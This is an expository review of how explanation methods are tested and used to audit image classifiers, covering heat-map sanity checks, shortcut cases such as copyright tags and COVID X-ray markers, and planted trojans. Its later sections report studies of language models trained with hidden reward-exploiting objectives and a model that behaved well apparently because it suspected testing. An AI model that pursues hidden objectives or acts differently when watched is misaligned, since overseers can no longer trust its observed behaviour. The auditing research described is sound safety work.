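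This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the method safe for an audit. On ordinary photographs with one central object, an auditor would still get much the same map from a trained network as from a random one. She couldn't tell whether that was because both networks depended on the object or because the method was tracing its edges.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, include several of the developers of LRP, which also scores poorly on the test. Their interest in the outcome is obvious, but their main argument is convincing. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, contains the factor

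(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps in a small area, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, provided C is small. The test then records a large change, which counts as success. A method that ignored the network and printed noise would get an excellent score, and gradient maps are rather noisy. The test can therefore raise doubts about a method but can't be used to rank methods.

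Randomising the top layers of a network also leaves part of its processing intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. In networks with skip connections, information also travels around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, many of its label scores stayed closely related to the original ones.

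A more recent variant compares the calculations behind the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* treats an attribution as a large collection of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels and measures the distance between two such collections. This distance separates trained from randomised networks even where their heat maps look alike, so the calculation can depend on the network's weights without the heat map showing it. This may interest developers of attribution methods, but it is of little help to an auditor who has only the heat map.

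### Deleting the important pixels

Deletion and insertion scores measure the effect of a map's pixels on the trained network itself. For deletion, a program blacks out the pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the original label. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(label | image without its top fraction *f* of pixels) d*f*

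A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

Suppose the boat photograph has four equal regions: the corner with the watermark, the hull, the mast and the sky. If a map ranks the corner first, blacking out the regions in its order might lower the probability from 95% to 10%, 9%, 8% and finally 5%, when the whole image is black. Its deletion score is about 0.19. The engineer's map, which ranks the corner last, might give 95%, 94%, 94%, 93% and 5%, for a score of about 0.83. In this case, the higher score correctly indicates that her map doesn't reflect the model.

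Like occlusion, deletion creates images unlike the training photographs, so the probability of "boat" may fall only because the black shapes confused the network. Binder and colleagues compare this with randomisation tests, which use an implausible network instead of implausible images. In their own version of deletion, they replaced patches with blurred copies to keep the image more natural. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from randomisation tests.

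In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unfamiliar images. The tester blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network is trained with blanked-out pixels, their unfamiliarity shouldn't lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels carried information about the label that the rest of the image lacked.

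However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one the auditor wanted to understand. Suppose the original classifier recognises boats by a watermark, and a perfectly faithful map highlights it. When the tester removes the watermark from every boat photograph, the new network will probably learn to recognise hulls and masts, its accuracy will hardly fall, and the faithful map will get a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels contain, and a classifier may have used only some of the information available to it. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a map always highlights the outline of the boat, removing those pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole. The tester also has to train new networks for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

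### Wafers, carpets and metal nuts

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used deletion scores to test whether the best explanation method depends on the network. Their main data were wafer maps, small images that mark each chip on a semiconductor wafer as working or defective. A classifier has to name the pattern of defects, such as a ring or a scratch.

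They matched each of four networks with the explanation method that seemed to suit its structure, which they call its native method. They used attention rollout for the vision transformer and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. They also used Grad-CAM for Swin, a transformer that keeps its information in a spatial grid, as a convolutional network does. In addition, they tested all four networks with RISE.

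To check how far the results depended on the kind of image, they repeated the work on photographs of manufactured things such as carpets, metal nuts and transistors, where the classifier has to decide whether an item has a defect. These are the deletion scores from one training run of each network:

| Network and native method | Wafers, native | Wafers, RISE | Wafers, native, blurred instead of blacked out | Products, native | Products, RISE |
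|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

On the wafers, rollout on the vision transformer scored much higher than Grad-CAM on the other networks in all three training runs. The transformer was the least accurate classifier, so a network's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its maps will score. The Grad-CAM maps for the convolutional networks were nearly useless. ResNet18's maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect.

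RISE beat every native method on the wafers and made the networks look about equally explicable, so Jia and colleagues reasonably infer that the differences between networks came mainly from the explanation methods. But the deletion score may have favoured RISE, because RISE finds important pixels by blacking out parts of the image, and the score judges the result by blacking out pixels too. RISE also needed 4,000 runs of the network per image, whereas rollout needs one.

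The wafer ranking changed when the program blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of blacking them out. ResNet18 then had the best score and the vision transformer was nearly the worst. Jia and colleagues argue that black is the natural choice for wafers because it already marks areas with no wafer, while blurring may leave part of a compact defect visible. That is a sensible reason to trust the first ranking more for wafers, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where black has no special meaning.

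On the product photographs, Grad-CAM outperformed RISE for all three networks that used Grad-CAM. RISE still did worse with finer masks. The vision transformer's rollout maps had the worst deletion score of the native methods but overlapped best with the defects. The network may have been using something other than the defect, or the deletion score may have been misleading. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

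Each network had only one native method in the main comparison, so these results rank pairs of network and method and don't establish that rollout is better than Grad-CAM in general. The product experiment also used a single training run and networks pretrained on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues don't claim a universal ranking. They recommend that a company which shows its inspectors heat maps should also report a deletion score, the filling used to compute it, and a comparison with a method like RISE. This seems right, and such a report would have revealed the fixed blob at once.

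### Images with a known answer

Researchers can test attribution maps on images they design themselves, because they know which pixels contain the information about the class. XAI-TRIS is a set of 8-by-8-pixel images built for this purpose. Each contains a four-pixel shape like a Tetris piece, and the classifier has to use the shape to tell which of two classes the image belongs to. A good map should highlight those four pixels.

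Katakam tested his own method on four versions of the task. In the simplest, the shape is added to a noisy background. In the second, it multiplies the background's values, and in the third, it appears at a random place and angle. In the fourth, the label depends on an exclusive-or of pixel values. None of these values is informative alone, so the network has to consider them in combination.

When the shape moved around, the brightest pixel of the integrated-gradients map fell on it in 97% of images, compared with 77% for the plain gradient. When the shape multiplied the background, integrated gradients scored 10%, the gradient 30% and SmoothGrad 45%. A random map scored about 5 to 7% in these two tasks. On the exclusive-or task, integrated gradients and the plain gradient were right only about 20% of the time. Integrated gradients was therefore the most accurate of the three methods on one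 task and the least accurate on another, and a user whose classifier has learned something complicated usually won't know which of these tasks is most like her own.

One of Katakam's own variants scored 51% when the shape multiplied the background, ahead of all the others. It produces a single map from the whole training set and uses it for every image. This works when the shape is always in the same place, but the variant scored 10% when the shape moved. A single map also can't explain why the model gave different answers for different images.

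With synthetic images, researchers also know only where the designer put the information, not which parts of it the network used. If a network had learned to recognise the shape from two of its four pixels, a faithful map would highlight only those two and look half wrong. Researchers try to limit this problem by using networks that classify well, but Katakam's networks were right in only 80 to 94% of cases on the images with ordinary backgrounds.

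The images are also very unlike photographs. Those in CLEVR-XAI are somewhat closer. They are computer-generated scenes of metal and rubber objects, with a record of which pixels belong to each object. Katakam trained a larger network to decide which material was more common in a scene. Integrated gradients overlapped with the relevant objects slightly less than a random map did (0.109 against 0.130), and SmoothGrad did best of the established methods, at 0.179. But the network could have reached its answer from a few of the objects, and a map is marked down for not covering all of them.

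He also computed deletion scores for the same scenes. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and a random map all scored 0.479. Either two of the best-known attribution methods were no better than chance at finding pixels that mattered to this network, or they were better and the deletion score couldn't detect it.

### When the methods disagree

There is no accepted test, so people who get different maps from different methods have to choose between them in some other way. Lakkaraju's group at Harvard and colleagues elsewhere studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then measured how often common methods disagreed about the same prediction. Disagreements were frequent, and data scientists often settled them with ad hoc rules of thumb.

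Choosing the map that makes the most sense would be particularly dangerous. The engineer in the boat example might run two methods, see the hull highlighted in one map and an empty corner in the other, and discard the second map even though it correctly showed what the model relied on.

*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) compared how much attribution maps vary between methods with how much they vary between training runs of the same network. It covered 11 network designs and 12 attribution methods, and measured the distance between maps pixel by pixel after putting them on the same scale. Maps from different methods on one network differed far more than maps from one method on independently trained copies of the network.

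Some of that difference is probably superficial. A speckled gradient map and a smooth Grad-CAM cloud can differ greatly pixel by pixel even if both are centred on the same dog. The methods also measure different things, as the two-patch model showed, so two conflicting maps can both be correct. But the choice of method greatly affects what a user sees, and many users will take the result as a fact about the network.

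### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

The tests so far can show that a method fails on certain networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a whole group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can't be relied on for some common purposes.

Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

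Consider an image with a single pixel of brightness *x* = 0.5 and a black baseline, *x* = 0. Here are three possible models:

- *f* = *x*
- *g* = min(4*x*, 1 − *x*)
- *h* = min(5*x*, 0.5)

All three models output 0 for the baseline and 0.5 for the image. There is only one pixel, so completeness forces its attribution to be 0.5 in every case. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output of *f*, lowers that of *g* and leaves that of *h* unchanged. A user therefore can't tell from a positive attribution whether increasing a feature will raise the output, or whether it will have any effect at all. A pixel with zero attribution can also affect the output. The model |*x* − 0.25| − 0.25 outputs 0 for both the baseline and the image, so its pixel has an attribution of 0, although every small change in brightness changes the output.

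Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. Under their assumptions, for any choice of feature, behaviour near the image and attribution, there is a model that has exactly that behaviour and gets exactly that attribution for the feature.

They need two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, with a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in the chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

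Now suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a network reacts to small changes in a feature. Her sensitivity is the probability that she detects a reaction when there is one, and her specificity is the probability that she correctly reports none. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The same holds if she wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to change a decision, as a rejected loan applicant might.

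Both probabilities, however, are for the worst possible model, which training doesn't select. The theorem therefore shows that the attribution alone can't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong for trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance, although the last three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because they tested ten single pixels at a time, whereas people look at a heat map for regions. A map could correctly show that a watermark matters but fail to predict the effect of changing one pixel inside it.

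The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, integrated gradients and SHAP describe it correctly. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable by definition. Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE are outside the theorem because their attributions don't have to add up to the change in output, though this doesn't make them trustworthy. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of blacking out a feature completely when the baseline is black, because the baseline is then within the range the user is asking about. Attributions can still be misleading there, for instance when an image has two watermarks and either alone is enough for the model's prediction.

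Other proofs reach similar conclusions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. This is promising for images because neighbouring pixels are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the agency printed its watermark in two corners, one training run might produce a network that relies on the left corner, and another run might produce one that relies on the right. A stable ranking would be the same for both networks, so it would be unfaithful to at least one of them.

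Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, a program can try *n* random values of it and look for a change in the output. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the program never reports an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries are enough to detect an effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, though, and for a watermark of ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. An auditor who suspects the watermark can do much better by covering the whole of it and running the network once, but she has to suspect it first.

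## Auditing models with explanations

An explanation could help an auditor suspect the watermark in the first place. To study how much explanations help, researchers have audited real classifiers and planted faults in classifiers for other people to find.

### Four steps

An audit that uses explanations has four steps:

1. Inspect explanations of the model's answers.
2. Form a hypothesis about a fault, for example that the classifier recognises boats by the agency's watermark.
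3. Change the input or the model, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.
4. Measure how common the fault is.

An attribution map helps only with steps 1 and 2. A bright corner gives the auditor a reason to suspect the watermark, but the map may be unfaithful. Even an occlusion map, which includes a small test, doesn't show whether the watermark matters in other photographs.

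For step 3, she can crop the watermarked corner out of a photograph of a yacht. If the probability of "boat" falls sharply, she should also crop out a corner without a watermark to check whether any cropping has the same effect. She could instead switch off the channel she thinks detects the watermark, which would test the kind of causal claim DARPA now asks for in AI Forge.

Step 4 takes many photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that suits it. For the boat classifier, a program would take photographs that have no watermark and that the model does not label "boat", add the watermark to each, and compute

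score = (photographs now labelled "boat") / (photographs tested)

If adding the watermark to 1,000 photographs of dogs, cars and so on changes the label of 900 to "boat", the spurious score is 0.9. The score measures whether the watermark is enough to produce the label. The auditor also has to remove the watermark from real boat photographs, because the two tests can give different results. A classifier that had learned to recognise both hulls and watermarks could have a high spurious score and still label every yacht correctly without the watermark. The harm also depends on how often watermarks appear in the photographs that customers submit.

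Recent guidance for ecologists recommends much the same steps. In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) advise against relying on visual inspection alone. They recommend altering the images, comparing explanations across types of error, and combining maps from a whole test set. An ecologist could measure, for example, how often the highlighted area falls on the animal and how often it falls on snow, shadows or a boat's wake. In their own study of aerial photographs, explanations revealed false detections of harbour seals caused by backgrounds and seal-like shapes.

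### A horse with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in an image as a long list of statistics, which a linear classifier then uses to classify the image. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

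Layer-wise relevance propagation produced different heat maps for the two models. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's map highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. Researchers had used this benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

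To confirm the fault, they cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, which the Fisher vector model then labelled "horse". These tests are convincing because they include both removing and adding the tag, as well as a second model without the fault. The tests needed only the models' outputs, although making the heat maps required access to the internals.

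A fifth of the photographs cannot explain all of the model's performance on horses. Many of the others came from riding competitions, and in those the heat maps highlighted hurdles. The same model recognised boats mainly by the water below them. When the researchers tested it on a shipwreck lying on land, it classified the ship as an aeroplane.

People first spotted the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated part of the search with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). A program computes a heat map for every photograph with a certain label, then groups the maps by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with few links between them. A person then looks at some maps from each group. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles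 with other riding equipment.

SpRAy's more impressive discovery was that the neural network had learned to use padding at the edges of photographs as evidence of aeroplanes. The network needed square images, so a program had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip of sky. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing that the network used the strip. When they filled the space differently, the network's output changed a lot.

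Both cases show that heat maps can lead people to faults that accuracy scores do not reveal. But the cases don't show what proportion of faults people find this way, because nobody knows how many other faults the two models had.

### X-rays from the wrong hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, audited them and found that they relied on shortcuts, as reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) warned that such shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors in clinics.

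The training data gave strong reason for suspicion before any heat map was computed. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from a public collection assembled mostly from figures in scientific papers. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label perfectly. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

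DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for this drop. Simpler models did no better, and it did not help to count a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the American collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

Heat maps then suggested what the networks were using. The researchers used expected gradients, the variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. They also highlighted patients' shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images.

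The researchers also looked for differences by training a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. This method could reveal differences that a heat map had missed. The network changed the lungs, so the images contained genuine signs of disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, which suggests that the network had changed most of what they relied on.

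To confirm the hypothesis about the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's predicted odds by about a million. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output by more than the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's output by more. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

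The random patches make this a better test than covering one part of an image, because they show how much pasting anything into an X-ray changes the output. These figures come from single examples, however, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is. The evidence of its extent comes mainly from the test on X-rays from the Spanish hospitals, and even that test can miss shortcuts. Networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a classifier that used such cues might do well there without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This seems likely, though they did not measure that share directly.

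An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with "detective" models, each of which responds to a particular kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Because a detective doesn't explain a classifier, it doesn't need to be faithful to one, but somebody has to think of the shortcut before building the detective.

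### Faults that the auditor doesn't know about

Published successes are a biased sample because audits that find nothing rarely become papers. In an experiment with planted faults, researchers know which faults exist and can count how many an audit misses.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network correctly sorted 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods tested put considerable weight on the background. Heat maps were little help with wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained on the correct labels.

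They then asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Many participants noticed that the second model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended that model anyway.

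They were much firmer about the model trained on flipped labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they based this mainly on its predictions, which they could see were wrong. Predictions don't reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark, because it still labels the images correctly.

In the 2020 study, none of the participants were told which fault to look for, whereas the researchers' 2022 study varied whether they were told. The 2022 study included knee X-rays, photographs of dogs and hand X-rays, where the task is to estimate a child's age group. The researchers planted one of three features in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every feature.

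When the tag was present, heat maps for faulty models highlighted it, but maps for sound models often did too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one. On dog images, it scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so the sound model's map matched the tag-only map slightly better. An auditor who saw a bright tag in either map would still have to test whether the model relied on it.

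The maps were even less useful on images without the tag, where Adebayo and colleagues report that they did not alert anyone to the fault. This matters because an auditor who doesn't know about a hospital's tag may have no images that contain it. The blurred background was hard to detect in every condition, even for someone who knew to look for it.

For the second part of the study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some knew about the possible spurious features and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training images that had most influenced an answer, or only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

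| Explanation | Faulty model, people not told | Faulty model, people told | Sound model, people not told | Sound model, people told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No explanation led people who had not been warned to clearly reject the faulty model. All three lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but a company would probably still sell a classifier that its testers rated 3. Among people who knew what to look for, only those given TCAV scores rejected it. TCAV has an advantage here because it can test the tag directly as a concept, whereas people using a heat map must judge how bright the tag has to be to indicate a problem. TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models, so they would not have alerted anyone who hadn't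 thought of the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. That is possible, but a measurable difference between explanations of faulty and sound models would not be enough for most auditors, because they have no sound copy of their model to compare it with.

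### Finding an implanted trigger

A spurious feature usually gets into a model by accident, but an attacker can also plant one, called a trojan or backdoor, by adding altered images to the training data. The model then behaves normally until an image contains the planted feature, or trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal the fault.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test explanation methods. They implanted 12 in an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as redrawing the whole picture with the texture of wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which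 could make the classifier label a photograph "cicada". The patches worked on 92 to 98% of images and the styles on 82 to 100%, but the objects worked on only 31 to 43%.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the problem, giving each method an image that already contained the patch. They measured how closely the heat map matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. A real auditor would have a harder task, since she would first have to find an image with the trigger.

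Feature synthesis methods construct pictures that make the model give a certain answer, as feature visualisation does, so they don't need such an image. Casper and colleagues compared nine of them. Some of the most successful adjust an image generator until the patches it produces make the model more likely to give many different photographs the chosen label. Another, SNAFUE, then searches a collection of real pictures for ones that activate the network in a similar way to the synthetic patches, and keeps those that fool it best. The result is easier to describe because a person sees an actual fork instead of a strange shape with prongs.

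Groups of 100 people looked at the pictures from one method and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method let people identify the triggers more than half the time on average. People who saw pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. The usual form of feature visualisation, which builds images from waves, was among the worst, and visualising individual units inside the network was less useful than visualising the label. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers.

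Real audits would probably be harder, because auditors would not have eight options to choose from. Models also tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which probably makes them easier to find than other flaws. On the other hand, the experiment covered only 12 triggers in one main network, and participants judged a fixed set of pictures without being able to run their own tests to check a suspicion.

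Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that allows this, with funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme. As Turek describes it, the tool generates adversarial examples, which tend to show traces of the trigger if someone has poisoned the classifier. The user crops something suspicious, such as a patch of unusual colour, or copies its colour, and adds it to ordinary images. If the classifier gives them all the same wrong label, the user has confirmed the trojan. This procedure covers the first three steps of an audit.

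Turek reports that a person with the tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. He gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear, and it may not have lasted through six years of work on automated detection. The user doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because an approximate one works. This makes detection easier, but it also lets people other than the original attacker exploit the trojan.

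These experiments involve developers who want others to find the fault, but a model's owner can also make its explanations misleading on purpose.

### How much access an auditor needs

Many of these methods require the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't get. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, including data, code, documentation and internal test results.

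White-box access makes it easier to search for failures, because gradients show which change to an input would most affect the output. Without gradients, an auditor may need thousands of trials to find an input that causes a failure, or may never find one. White-box access also lets an auditor apply explanation methods to the inside of the model, and train it further to check for abilities that don't appear in its normal behaviour. Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. In the X-ray audit, for instance, the most valuable clue was that positive and negative images came from different sources, which the weights would not have shown as clearly.

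The main argument against wider access is security. A company may have invested heavily in a model, and each additional person who handles the weights could leak them or have them stolen. Training data may include private medical images or trade secrets. The 2024 paper proposes that the company could keep the model on its own computers and let auditors run white-box tools through an interface, or admit them to a secure site. Contracts could also make auditors liable for leaks, as in financial auditing. These measures would reduce the risk, but they cost money, and an auditor who uses the company's computers and tools depends on the company to some extent.

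Another objection is that internal access may be of little use if the tools are poor. The experiments with planted faults support this for attribution maps. They are more favourable to gradients for finding inputs that make a model fail, since most of the best methods for exposing trojans came from research on adversarial attacks. Black-box access was also enough for several of the confirming tests, such as pasting a copyright tag onto a picture of a car. The case for white-box access is therefore stronger when auditors are searching for faults than when they are confirming a suspected one.

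The paper's most modest recommendation is that an audit report should state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. This is hard to dispute, because a finding of no serious faults means much less if the auditors could only submit photographs than if they also had the weights and the training data.

### Auditing language models

Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, where the planted fault can be an objective instead of a visual trigger. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers commonly train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit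 some of these errors. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only submit prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour.

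This result is consistent with wider access helping, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. Four teams are also too few for a precise comparison. In addition, the training data contained documents that described the supposed errors in plain language. The developer of a real model is unlikely to have written down the fault that an auditor is looking for.

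*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, using 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's replies, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well in separate tests did not make the agent more successful so, as with the heat maps, an explanation could contain useful information that the investigator did not use well.

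Laboratories have also started to include evidence from inside the model in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. Researchers found internal representations connected with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

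The model's replies were enough to raise the suspicion, but the internal tools gave the researchers a way to test it, because no change to the prompt could reliably stop the model from behaving as if it were being tested. This is step 3 of an audit, except that the researchers changed the model instead of the input. The developer was also auditing its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit without the weights. Suppressing a representation may have side effects, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the researchers had interpreted the representation correctly.

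## Improving the design of models

Developers also use explanations to change how they build, train and run image models. One way to judge how much an explanation contributed to an improvement is to ask whether developers would have made the same change just by testing several designs and keeping the most accurate.

### A finer first layer

Zeiler and Fergus started with the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first-layer filters can be viewed directly as tiny pictures. For the higher layers, they used a deconvnet, which keeps one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero and runs the network's steps in reverse until it reaches the pixels. The result shows the pattern in a particular photograph that produced the activation.

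The pictures showed two problems. Most first-layer filters responded to very fine or very broad patterns, with few in between. The second layer's pictures also contained aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling a fine one too sparsely. The first layer moved its filters 4 pixels at a time. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, readings taken every 4 pixels repeat only every 20, so later layers receive what looks like much broader stripes. Readings taken every 2 pixels are close enough together to capture the real stripes.

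Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2. The aliasing disappeared from the second layer's pictures. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses (the top-5 error) fell from 18.1% for their copy of the original network to 16.5%.

Some of this gain may not have come from the visualisations. The new network also had full connections in its middle layers, where the original had sparse ones because its designers had split it across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus don't report the effect of each change separately. They improved the result further, to 16.0%, by adding channels to the middle layers, a change that wasn't based on any visualisation.

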